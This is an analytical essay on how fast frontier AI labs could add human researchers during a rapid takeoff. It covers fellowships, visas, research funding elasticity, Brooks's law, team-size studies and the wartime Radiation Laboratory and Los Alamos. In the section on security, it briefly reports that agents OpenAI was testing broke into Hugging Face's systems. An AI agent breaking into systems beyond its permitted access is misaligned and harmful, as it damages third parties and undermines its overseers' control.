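Universities can't respond quickly enough to a fast takeoff because a doctorate takes about five years. Most people who finish in 2027 will have started around 2022. US universities award only a few thousand doctorates in computer science a year, and only some of those are in machine learning. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the supply of graduates with relevant degrees was growing, but that demand appeared to be growing faster. China already produces more AI-relevant doctorates than the United States, and its numbers are rising faster. However, US labs may struggle to get visas and security clearance for many of those graduates.

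Conversion programmes are quicker. They take people who are good at mathematics or programming and give them a few months of supervised AI research.

| Programme | Intake | Length | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 since early 2025 | 4 months | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Residency | About 30 a year | 6 months | Nearly all who performed well got an offer |
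| MATS | About 120 per cohort | 10 to 12 weeks | About 80% work in AI safety or security, at labs and elsewhere |

OpenAI started its six-month residency in April 2022 for researchers and engineers who were not working on AI. Residents earn about $105,000 over the six months, and according to Lazarus, everyone who had received a full-time offer by July 2025 had accepted it. The job advertisement for OpenAI's *Residency 2026* says only that some residents may be considered for full-time roles. Even if all 30 residents stayed, they would add about as many researchers in a year as OpenAI may now be hiring each month, based on the rough estimate from its job listings.

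Anthropic's programme began with a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have now taken part. If 35% of them joined the company, it has gained about 70 researchers, or roughly 40 a year. Anthropic hired them to work on AI safety, so it would not necessarily choose them to speed up model development.

MATS is an independent fellowship in AI safety research. It trained 446 people in its first four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, and has since moved to three cohorts a year. At 120 people per cohort, it could train 360 a year. Of its former fellows, 80% work in safety or security, but some of them are at nonprofits or in government, so the share at frontier labs must be lower. MATS also has a survey of 123 former fellows, but it overrepresents successful ones, who were more likely to respond.

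A lab could pay for many more fellows but would also need people to supervise them. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, and some of those mentors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At that ratio, 1,000 fellows would need more than 800 mentors. Most mentors presumably spend only a few hours a week on mentoring, but in a takeoff those hours would come from the people whose time is scarcest.

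### Why higher spending adds few people

When labs spend more on researchers, part of the money goes to people they would have employed anyway. The supply of researchers is inelastic in the short run (higher pay attracts few additional people) because the skills take years to learn.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US survey data on wages to show that scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Since salaries make up most research spending, Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the government gets for its money may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so some of the additional public research displaced private research.

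A research workforce can grow much more slowly than its funding, even over five years. Between 1998 and 2003, spending by the US National Institutes of Health rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen report that over the same period, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

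It is also hard to show that the money led to more science. Biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. Scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who narrowly missed one, though that comparison used grants from 1980 to 2000. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers ignores their quality. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly finds no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research.

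Epoch AI's *GATE* puts the elasticity of research labour with respect to spending at about 0.35, so doubling spending adds only about 27% more labour. To double research labour, spending would have to rise about sevenfold. Epoch AI considers elasticities from 0.25 to 1, at which doubling spending would add between 19% and 100% more labour.

The NIH figures allow a rough check. If a 76% increase in real spending caused all of the growth in staff, the elasticity was about 0.29 for postdocs and 0.22 for senior faculty, both somewhat below Epoch AI's central value. The true effect may have been even smaller, because the number of postdocs had been rising since the early 1980s. But it may also have been larger, because some of the money paid for equipment, technicians and graduate students, which neither count includes.

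Other evidence suggests more strongly that spending can add research jobs. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of industries in developed countries and of companies in France, which found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 4.3% more on their own research. The increase went towards more research jobs as well as higher labour costs. But an industry can spend years recruiting from other industries and from abroad, so the result is a better guide to what labs could achieve over a decade than over six months.

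A single lab can also hire from its rivals, as Anthropic has, so its own supply of labour is much more elastic than the whole field's. An elasticity of 0.35 is more realistic for a takeoff in which every lab tries to expand at once. In that case, a lab with 1,000 researchers who cost $1.3 million each would have to spend 68% more to get 20% more labour:

1.2^(1/0.35) ≈ 1.68

The extra cost would be about $890 million a year, or $4.4 million for each of the 200 additional researchers. Only $260 million of that would pay the new researchers at the old rate, and the rest would raise everyone's pay. For labs as rich as OpenAI and Anthropic, the more serious problem is that a larger budget doesn't increase the number of qualified people within a few months.

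A short boom may also deter people who would have to change careers. The NIH budget stopped growing after 2003, and by 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 level in real terms. Many young researchers who had entered the field during the boom then struggled to win their own grants. A physicist who joins an AI lab during a takeoff takes a similar risk, because AI might be able to do the new job within a year or two. Labs could compensate for that risk by paying much of the salary in advance, as Meta reportedly offered to do for some recruits in 2025.

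### What delays someone who wants to join

| Recruit | Likely wait |
|---|---|
| Employee of another company in California | A few weeks |
| Senior researcher with an enforceable non-compete or garden leave | 6 to 12 months |
| Person abroad with an O-1 visa for extraordinary ability | A few months |
| Person abroad who needs a new H-1B visa | About 7 to 18 months |
| Newcomer who first completes a fellowship | 6 to 7 months from the application deadline |

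Notice periods are usually the shortest of these delays. Most US employees can legally leave at any time, though two weeks' notice is customary. In the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, contracts for senior staff often require up to three months.

A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a competitor for a set period after they leave. Under garden leave, the employer keeps paying someone who has resigned but gives them no work. FutureSearch expects terms of 6 to 12 months to delay some senior researchers who want to join newer AI companies. This is a forecaster's judgement, and it doesn't show how many contracts contain such terms.

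These terms probably matter less in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, because state law makes almost all employee non-competes void. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the law still varies by state. Delays of 6 to 12 months seem most likely for people working outside California, including in London.

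Non-competes mainly affect people who already work for a rival lab. A mathematician at a university or an engineer at a bank is unlikely to have one that covers frontier AI, though an academic may want to finish the teaching year. Recruits who know the most about frontier AI may therefore start later than those who know much less.

Visas affect much of the pool, because noncitizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates from US universities, according to the White House. Foreign students have usually been able to work for a year or more after graduating, and H-1B visa holders can generally switch employers as soon as the new employer files a petition.

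Someone abroad who needs a first H-1B has a much longer wait. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year. They register candidates in March, and those selected by lottery can start work in October. A lab that decided to hire in March would wait about seven months, while one that decided in April would have to enter the next lottery and wait about 18 months. Since February 2026 the lottery has favored higher-paid jobs, which helps the labs but doesn't change the October start date.

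In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions, mainly those for workers outside the country. His proclamation set the fee to expire after 12 months unless he extended it. The fee makes little difference to a frontier lab, because it is less than a tenth of what an average Anthropic employee costs in a year. Universities and startups would find it much harder to pay, so the fee could reduce the competition labs face for candidates from abroad.

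An O-1 visa avoids the lottery and has no annual limit. For an additional fee, the government decides on a petition within 15 working days, though preparing the evidence and getting an appointment at a consulate take longer. The visa suits researchers with well-known papers or awards, but a talented engineer with no public record of their work would have trouble qualifying. A lab could also employ people in its offices abroad, if it were willing to give them access to its most sensitive models.

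### Whether AI makes less experienced recruits useful

Labs might reply that they no longer need people with years of machine learning experience. Agents can write the code, explain the lab's software and summarise the literature, so a good physicist could contribute after a few weeks. If that is right, hundreds of thousands of people would qualify, and a lab could choose those who can start soonest.

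Conversion programmes offer some evidence that people from other fields can move into AI research. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate or machine learning experience, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. People in any demanding field can also develop the autonomy and judgement that Anthropic's hiring managers look for.

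But these results come from people who got through a very selective process. OpenAI holds residents to the same technical standard in mathematics and programming as its full-time staff, according to Lazarus. The fellows also had help deciding what to work on, which is the part of research that is hardest for agents. Anthropic's mentors proposed the project ideas, and fellows chose among them and developed them with a mentor. Their success shows that a newcomer can carry out a good research project within four months, but it is weaker evidence that the same person could decide which project was worth doing.

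The doubling of the NIH budget suggests the same difficulty. In a biomedical laboratory, a senior scientist called the principal investigator sets the direction, while postdocs and graduate students do most of the experiments. As the budget doubled, the number of postdocs grew rapidly, but the number of principal investigators barely changed. The extra money mostly paid for more people to carry out research, and that is also the part of AI research that agents are taking over fastest.

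The crucial question is therefore how well judgement transfers between fields. A physicist knows how to design a controlled experiment and tell a real effect from noise, but she doesn't know which improvements in a small model tend to disappear in a large one. An AI agent with access to the lab's unpublished results could tell her what the lab has tried. But an agent that could also teach her to judge what to try next would be close to making that judgement itself, so she might not be needed for long.

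People from outside the field could be more useful in narrower jobs. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds highly realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. A chemist or an accountant knows what such tasks look like in practice, and agents could do much of the programming. Outside specialists could also check agents' work in their own field, which would reduce the workload of the lab's researchers.

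Labs could avoid much of the delay by training people before they need them. Former fellows already form a small reserve. More than 100 of Anthropic's past fellows did not join the company, and some MATS graduates have moved into developing models, including two who reported in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* that they worked on pre-training at Anthropic. But most former fellows work on safety, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that only about 600 people worldwide do technical safety research full time. If the labs moved 200 of them to making models more capable, safety research would lose a third of its technical staff just as AI began to improve much faster.

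## Adding people to a running project: IBM's OS/360 and later evidence

When recruits arrive at a lab, existing staff have to train them and find them useful work. The best-known warning about how this can go wrong comes from OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote in the 1960s for a new line of mainframes. When the project fell behind schedule, its manager, Fred Brooks, added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an "outrageous oversimplification", and later researchers have mostly tried to find out when it holds.

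### What happened on OS/360

IBM announced the new computers in 1964 and released OS/360 in March 1966. Brooks says that more than 1,000 people worked on the system at its peak, including programmers, writers and clerks, and that the whole project took perhaps 5,000 person-years. So IBM was not short of people, at least in total.

One of the mistakes Brooks regretted most was his choice of who would write the specifications. The manager of the design group said his ten people could do it well in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised that his 150 people, who would otherwise have had nothing to do, could finish on time. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late anyway, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

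A lab that hires quickly could face the same temptation. If only a few dozen people are good at choosing experiments, several hundred recruits may have to wait for them, and managers may let the recruits choose for themselves to keep them busy. Bad choices would use up compute, but they would probably do less damage than they did at IBM, because separate experiments don't have to fit together like the parts of an operating system.

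### Why extra people can cause delay

Brooks illustrates his law with a small project. Three people are supposed to do 12 person-months of work in four months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months remain and the deadline is two months away. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people working on the project. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month to do seven person-months of work, so they miss the deadline.

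The team of five would still finish sooner than the original three. Without the recruits, the project would take five months. With them, five people would finish the last seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, for a total of 4.4 months. The recruits delay the project only if adding them creates more than three person-months of other work, a quarter of the original estimate.

Brooks thought that adding people to a running project could easily delay it. If a team grows from three people to five, the manager has to divide the work into five parts instead of three, which wastes some of what has already been done and means more testing when the team puts the parts together. A larger team also spends more time keeping everyone informed.

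The effort needed to redivide the work depends on what a lab wants the recruits to do. A newcomer who starts a separate experiment doesn't take over part of anyone else's work. The training run for a flagship model is closer to OS/360, because the data, the code and the model design all have to work together by a deadline. Labs would probably gain more by putting recruits on new projects than by adding them to the most urgent one.

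### How many people need to talk to each other

If everyone on a project has to talk to everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten people have 45 links and 100 people have 4,950, so increasing the staff tenfold increases the number of links 110-fold.

Organizations avoid most of these links by dividing people into teams. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to people outside their team, there are 45 links within each team and another 45 among the ten leaders, for a total of 495. A company of 1,000 can group its 100 team leaders into tens in the same way.

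| People | Possible links | Links with groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |

With groups of ten, the number of links grows almost exactly in proportion to headcount. However, news from one junior researcher may have to pass through four other people to reach another. The most senior leaders each belong to three groups and have 27 links, compared with nine for an ordinary team member. A hierarchy therefore saves most people's time partly by using more of senior staff's time, which a lab in a takeoff can least spare.

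Modular work also reduces the need for communication. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in the 1970s that programmers should know how to use each other's parts of a system but not how those parts work inside. Brooks disagreed at first. On OS/360 he wanted every programmer to see everything, and within about six months the project's shared workbook was five feet thick, with some 150 pages added or changed each day. In the 1995 edition of his book, he accepted that Parnas had been right.

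Collaboration data also show far fewer links than the formula allows. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, traced who edited whose code in 201 open-source projects. The number of colleagues whose code a developer edited grew with team size up to about 50 people, then stayed roughly the same.

Research is probably harder to divide into modules than software. A researcher can use a colleague's training code without reading it, but would often benefit from knowing which of that colleague's experiments failed. If a lab keeps its teams separate to save time, some will repeat each other's mistakes. AI agents that can search all of a lab's results should reduce this problem.

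### When extra people help

Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick tested Brooks's reasoning in the 1980s and early 1990s with computer simulations of software projects. In their model, newcomers worked more slowly than experienced staff and took up their colleagues' time, and communication used a growing share of everyone's day as the team grew. In the simulations, adding people to a late project always raised its cost but did not always delay it. The project finished later only if the lost productivity outweighed everything the new people contributed before the end.

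*Brooks' Law Revisited* (Hsia, Hsu and Kung, 1999), another simulation study, reached the same conclusion about cost and found that extra people caused delay only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. According to the reference entry *Brooks's law*, the software engineer Steve McConnell objected in 1999 that the law seemed to apply only to the final phases of a project, and that managers often can't tell whether they have reached them.

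For OpenAI or Anthropic, the higher cost would hardly matter, so these results are more encouraging than Brooks's original rule. But they follow from the simulations' assumptions about training and communication.

Those assumptions are hard to test on real projects because managers base hiring partly on the schedule. Abdel-Hamid gives the example of a project that took 380 days and 2,200 person-days, for which another method might have predicted 237 days. If managers had believed that prediction, they would have staffed the project differently, and it might not have taken 380 days, so the 38% gap isn't a reliable measure of the method's error. For the same reason, we can't learn what extra staff do to a late project just by checking whether heavily staffed projects finish late.

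An analysis by QSM, which sells software-estimation tools, has this weakness. QSM found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, and that small projects got some benefit from extra staff. That benefit disappeared at around 100,000 lines of code, and on large projects the main harm was to quality and cost. For a lab, lower quality could be worse than delay, because a subtle mistake in an experiment can misdirect later work.

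### Team size in open-source software

Open-source projects record every change and who made it, so researchers have used them to measure how output varies with team size. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that larger groups were more productive per person. They studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors each, comparing the number of people active in each five-day period with the number of changes they submitted. On average, output grew as the 4/3 power of the number of active developers, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much.

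They suggest two explanations. One person's change may prompt others to correct it or build on it. A larger group is also more likely to include an exceptionally productive person, who may do a large share of the work. If the second explanation is right, labs have a reason to hire widely, as long as they can quickly recognize the exceptional recruits and give them enough compute.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers, and measured output by the number of characters people changed in a week. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, report that output per team member fell with team size raised to the power −0.86. Doubling the team therefore increased total output by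 only about 10%:

2 × 2^(−0.86) ≈ 1.10

That figure is probably too low for a company. Someone who fixed one small error nine months earlier counts as a full team member, while an employee works every day. Among people active in a given week, output per person fell by about 22% each time the team doubled.

Maillart and Sornette argue that the two studies disagree mainly because they looked at different projects. The benefit of larger groups faded above 30 to 50 contributors, and Scholtes and his colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each study's method to the other's projects. The choice of projects explained part of the disagreement, but differences in measurement explained more. The 2014 study seems to have used only periods with a highly significant result, which excluded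 those in which team size made little difference. The first few days of a project strongly influenced the 2016 study's result.

The 2014 result could also reflect busy periods. A release date or a serious bug brings in more contributors and gives each of them more to do, so the number of people and the output per person would rise together even if neither caused the other. Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, found that the same individuals do more when they have more collaborators, on both Wikipedia and the code-hosting site GitHub. This makes it less likely that large groups simply attract more productive people, but the finding could still reflect busy periods.

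The 2022 study by Gote and colleagues is probably the best guide for a frontier lab. It deliberately included projects across a wide range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 people. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team reduced average output per person by 22% to 30%, so total output rose by 40% to 56%. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.6. The AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 for coding labour is at the bottom of this range.

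Even these numbers measure how much code people changed, not how useful it was. They also compare projects of different sizes, so they don't show what happens in the months after one team doubles. Gut and Goldman cite a study of company projects by Lavazza and colleagues, which in most cases found no statistically reliable effect of size in either direction. Results can also depend on the software used to extract the data. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of software development with four such tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study.

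### Large and small research teams

Team size may affect the choice of what to investigate differently from how it affects writing code. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared how much more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 "disrupted" their fields. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced that work as a starting point.

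Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work than large teams, which more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so a preference for small groups among more original scientists could explain only part of it. But the measure of disruption can be misleading. A paper with a long list of references tends to score lower, because later papers are more likely to cite at least one item on the list.

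A lab could respond by creating more small teams instead of enlarging its existing ones. It would then need more people who can lead a team and choose its direction, and they are the hardest to recruit. If it enlarges its teams, the newcomers will mostly help develop ideas the lab already has.

### How soon newcomers become productive

The best direct measurements of ramp-up time come from software engineering. Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus (2010) tracked how many tasks developers completed each month after joining a project. The number levelled off within a few months on small and medium-sized projects and within 12 months on a large one. When they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising after three years. The six months assumed in the earlier examples is therefore reasonable for routine work but optimistic for the most difficult work.

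Comparable data on AI researchers are scarce. One substitute is a 2008 study by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda of leading financial analysts, whose performance is publicly ranked. Analysts who changed employers did worse for at least five years on average, but those who moved with colleagues, or to a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline. If AI research is similar, people who move to a frontier lab from a university or a smaller company should adapt more easily than average, and teams hired together should do better still.

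Newcomers also have to work mainly on code that other people wrote. In the data from Gote and colleagues, productivity was much lower on teams whose members edited each other's code more. Asking an experienced colleague for help can save a newcomer days, but there may be too few of them to ask. By September 2026, Anthropic had about 1.7 people in their first year for each person who had been there longer.

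AI assistants seem to help new engineers make their first contributions sooner. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring engineers' productivity, reported in 2025 that new engineers who used AI every day completed their tenth code change in roughly half the time of those who didn't use it. The groups may have differed in other ways, since keen or capable engineers may be more likely to use AI. Completing ten changes is also a weak test of a new engineer when an agent can write most of the code.

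It is more doubtful that these engineers have learned the job faster. In a January 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. They averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. Some people who asked the assistant to explain things did well on the test, so the effect on learning depends a lot on how people use the assistant.

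The experiment lasted only about an hour and used an assistant less capable than the agents of late 2026. Still, it suggests that agents shorten the part of ramp-up that matters least in a takeoff, because judging an agent's work requires the kind of understanding that the engineers with an assistant were slower to acquire.

### Security checks and restricted access

A recruit also needs permission to see the lab's code, results and unreleased models. Labs can do background checks while a candidate is working out their notice, so the checks may add no delay. A US government clearance takes much longer, and can take more than half a year for top-secret work. Frontier labs don't generally require one for research, but that could change if a government began to treat their models as a national security matter.

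Even after someone starts, a lab may limit what they can see. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of some new models to staff working on them. During o1's development, for example, people could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for the project. Anthropic's strengthened safeguards of May 2025 included a rule requiring a second person to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

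Events in 2026 gave labs further reason for caution. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI later confirmed. In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls on its Astra model. Such a pause also affects experienced researchers, so adding staff would not prevent the delay.

Restricted access may slow recruits more than long-serving staff, who remember many results that they could no longer look up. A recruit has to get permission to see each of those results, and an onboarding agent can explain only the material that the recruit is allowed to see. A lab could give all its recruits full access on their first day, but it would know least about them during a rapid hiring drive.

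### A ceiling on useful research effort

So far, larger teams have meant smaller gains from each extra person. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the gains eventually stop. He contrasts research with ordinary production, where a company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make the same product twice as fast. A lab that doubles its researchers gains almost nothing if the new ones repeat the existing work, because a second copy of an idea is worthless. The lab has to find different useful tasks for the new researchers and then combine the results.

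Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join it, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelization technology. The amount of research effort a lab can actually use is then the smaller of two quantities:

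usable effort = min(available effort, effort that current tools can coordinate)

Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 4,000 researchers and its tools can coordinate 5,000. Another 500 would all be useful, but if the lab added 2,000, half would contribute nothing. Most takeoff models have no such limit, because they apply the same exponent however many researchers there already are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a related point, credited to Trammell, that a growing research population would take on the most easily divided tasks first, so each additional task would be harder to divide than the last.

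Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than this ceiling. If that is still true, a lab that hires 20% more people will probably be able to use them. But agents count towards the ceiling too. Once they supply all the effort a lab can coordinate, another person is useful only for doing work that agents can't do or for building better tools to coordinate the agents. Engineers who are good at building those tools could be more useful in a takeoff than many additional experimenters.

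AI workers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records directly, without years of education or onboarding. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. After that, adding agents would help only as fast as coordination tools improved. Experiments would still take time, because many steps in training a model depend on the results of earlier ones.

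Trammell also points out that copies of today's models tend to share the same biases and approach problems in similar ways. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. This gives labs a reason to keep hiring people from varied backgrounds even when they have plenty of AI agents, though he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

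Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show at what group size agents start to duplicate each other's work or spend too much time coordinating, and whether better tools raise that size. The time is fixed because research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and the resulting slowdown could otherwise be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

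NanoGPT is a favourable case because an agent can test an idea quickly and the score is clear. At a frontier lab, an important experiment may take weeks, and researchers may disagree about what its result means, so the ceiling for that work is probably lower than in the NanoGPT experiment. A lab could learn more by running a similar test on its own research, with mixed teams of people and agents, before deciding how many people to hire.

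## Emergency growth in wartime: the MIT Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the US government built two very large research laboratories within a few years. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed radar, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the atomic bomb. Both had ample money, an urgent purpose and government help with recruiting, so they show how fast a research workforce can grow when a state treats the research as an emergency.

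### Staff numbers from opening to 1945

The Radiation Laboratory opened in late 1940 with 30 physicists and grew to almost 3,900 people, according to the American Institute of Physics. On average, its staff doubled about every eight months. Safekipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* puts the staff at over 1,000 by the end of 1942, though Safekipedia is a simplified encyclopedia and its figure is less reliable than the Institute's figures. If that figure is about right, the staff doubled every five months until the end of 1942 and every 16 months afterwards.

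Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. The official account, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), reports that the working population there doubled about every nine months. Its payroll figures also allow a rough estimate of how civilian staff grew. Monthly civilian pay, excluding the construction workers and labourers of 1943, rose from about $50,000 in June 1943 to $160,000 a year later and $305,000 in June 1945, when it averaged about $275 per civilian. If average pay was the same in earlier years, the civilian staff doubled in about seven months during the first year and 13 months during the second.

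| Date | Radiation Laboratory | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 | 30 | – |
| End of 1942 | Over 1,000 | – |
| June 1943 | – | About 180 civilians (estimated) |
| June 1944 | – | About 580 civilians (estimated) |
| May 1945 | – | 2,231, including 1,109 civilians |
| August 1945 | Almost 3,900 | – |

Soldiers kept Los Alamos growing as civilian hiring slowed. The laboratory had only civilian staff for its first five months, but by May 1945 it had 1,055 men from the army's Special Engineer Detachment. The largest group of these soldiers was technicians, rather than scientists as among the civilians, and about 29% of the soldiers had a college degree. The Radiation Laboratory's total also covers all kinds of staff, so its scientific workforce must have grown more slowly than the rise from 30 physicists to 3,900 employees suggests.

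Even the figure of 2,231 people at Los Alamos excludes most of those who kept the site running. In *Manhattan District History*, a volume on the nonscientific side of the project, Truslow (1973) counts about 1,700 Civil Service employees in March 1945 and several hundred military police and army engineers. The site therefore had roughly one support worker for each laboratory employee.

Anthropic's headcount has recently doubled about every 8.4 months from a base of 940 people, as fast as either wartime laboratory grew on average. The Radiation Laboratory started from 30 people, and once it had reached a size similar to Anthropic's base, it grew only about half as fast as Anthropic has. At that slower rate, a lab with 1,000 researchers would add about 140 in three months, 290 in six and 670 in a year.

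### Where the scientists came from

The Radiation Laboratory benefited from starting more than a year before the United States entered the war, when most American physicists were still at universities. The National Defense Research Committee, the government's coordinating body for military research, chose the physicist Lee DuBridge to direct it. The laboratory eventually drew researchers from 69 universities, according to the reference site doc.surf. In ETHW's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever*, Stever recalls that his thesis adviser at Caltech left for MIT when the laboratory started, and a young instructor took over. Universities could manage for a few years with fewer professors, so the government had a reserve of capable physicists to draw on.

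By 1943 that reserve was largely gone. Hawkins and his co-authors write that the country's scientists were already fully mobilized, and that many who wanted to join Los Alamos had commitments they couldn't break. Two of its most important early recruits, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, came from the Radiation Laboratory. Los Alamos was much like a frontier lab today in that many of the people it most wanted already had important jobs in related work.

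Los Alamos started quickly by moving whole research groups. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had been coordinating research at several universities, and teams from California, Minnesota, Wisconsin, Stanford and Purdue moved to New Mexico with their projects. The Wisconsin group also brought two particle accelerators, and a group from Princeton went to Harvard, learned to operate its cyclotron, took it apart and shipped it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the laboratory could begin work much earlier because it did not have to wait for new machines.

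Personal contacts worked well for recruiting senior scientists. Los Alamos needed only a few of them, its staff usually knew them already, and many were eager to come. Junior scientists were harder to find because the laboratory needed many more of them and secrecy rules prevented recruiting trips to universities. It relied instead on a dean from Brown University and an official from the National Roster, a government register of scientific and technical staff, who could make those visits. Technicians and administrators were harder still to persuade. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, only scientists could learn anything about the purpose of the work. Everyone else had to accept a job without knowing what it was or where they would be working.

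Los Alamos could not offer much money. It paid some scientists at their previous rate and others according to their degrees and experience. Salaries above $400 a month were almost frozen, and the government took a year to approve any system of raises. Some technicians earned more than the younger scientists, because the laboratory had to pay them the market rate.

Housing also limited growth. Los Alamos had planned for about 100 scientists and was soon short of homes, water and power. It twice had to put staff in a lodge 14 miles away, and later offered machinists a bonus if they came without their families. A government that moved AI research to a remote site for security might have the same problem, though a frontier lab in San Francisco would not.

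### How far the government could direct people

The government could persuade other employers to give people up. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, helped to get scientists released from other war research. But Los Alamos and the other atomic bomb sites still had to compete with other important war programmes for staff during a critical labour shortage, according to *General Personnel*, a history by the Manhattan District, the army organization in charge of the bomb project.

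The draft gave the government more direct power. The average scientific or technical employee at Los Alamos was under 30, so the army could have called up most of the men. The laboratory had to ask for deferments without telling the draft authorities what the men did. In February 1944 the War Department stopped allowing deferments for men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. The army then drafted the laboratory's youngest specialists and assigned them back to Los Alamos as soldiers.

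Most of the Special Engineer Detachment came directly from army training schools. Truslow writes that the army chose its members for their education and experience, and that most were engineers or had similar scientific backgrounds. This was probably the wartime method least like anything a company can do, because the soldiers had no choice of employer and the laboratory did not have to outbid anyone.

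Morale suffered among the soldiers. They often did the same work as civilians, but unlike many civilians, married soldiers could not bring their wives to the site. Research groups worked long and irregular hours, which conflicted with barracks duties. Promotion depended on a military commander, and for several months he and the laboratory had no settled policy for rewarding good technical work.

### Teaching newcomers under secrecy rules

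In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first arrivals at Los Alamos a short course of lectures on what was known about the bomb, including how a chain reaction would develop, how much material it would need and what could make it fail. At conferences later that month, the staff discussed what they still had to find out and planned the research. Some people attended before moving to the site permanently, so they could start preparing early.

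Serber's audience was unusually easy to teach because most of them were already physicists, and a few lectures could cover the main ideas because hardly anyone had worked on bomb design yet. Recruits to a frontier lab have years of experiments and a huge amount of code to learn, but AI agents can answer each recruit's questions, which Serber could not do for hundreds of people.

Oppenheimer's staff also resisted the army's usual practice of telling people only what they needed for their own task. Many had seen the practice slow other war research. They accepted an isolated site, limits on travel and eventually censorship of their mail, and in return they could talk freely within the laboratory. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly colloquium and get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems. OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for o1,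 letting staff discuss the model only with cleared colleagues.

Communication with other parts of the bomb project was much worse. At first, only named representatives could exchange information with the related laboratory in Chicago, and only on approved topics. Los Alamos learned partly by accident that uranium hydride existed, even though it seemed a promising bomb material at the time. Its governing board also complained that it could not schedule work properly because it got poor estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive. These problems suggest that secrecy between sites can waste much of the time an emergency project gains by hiring quickly.

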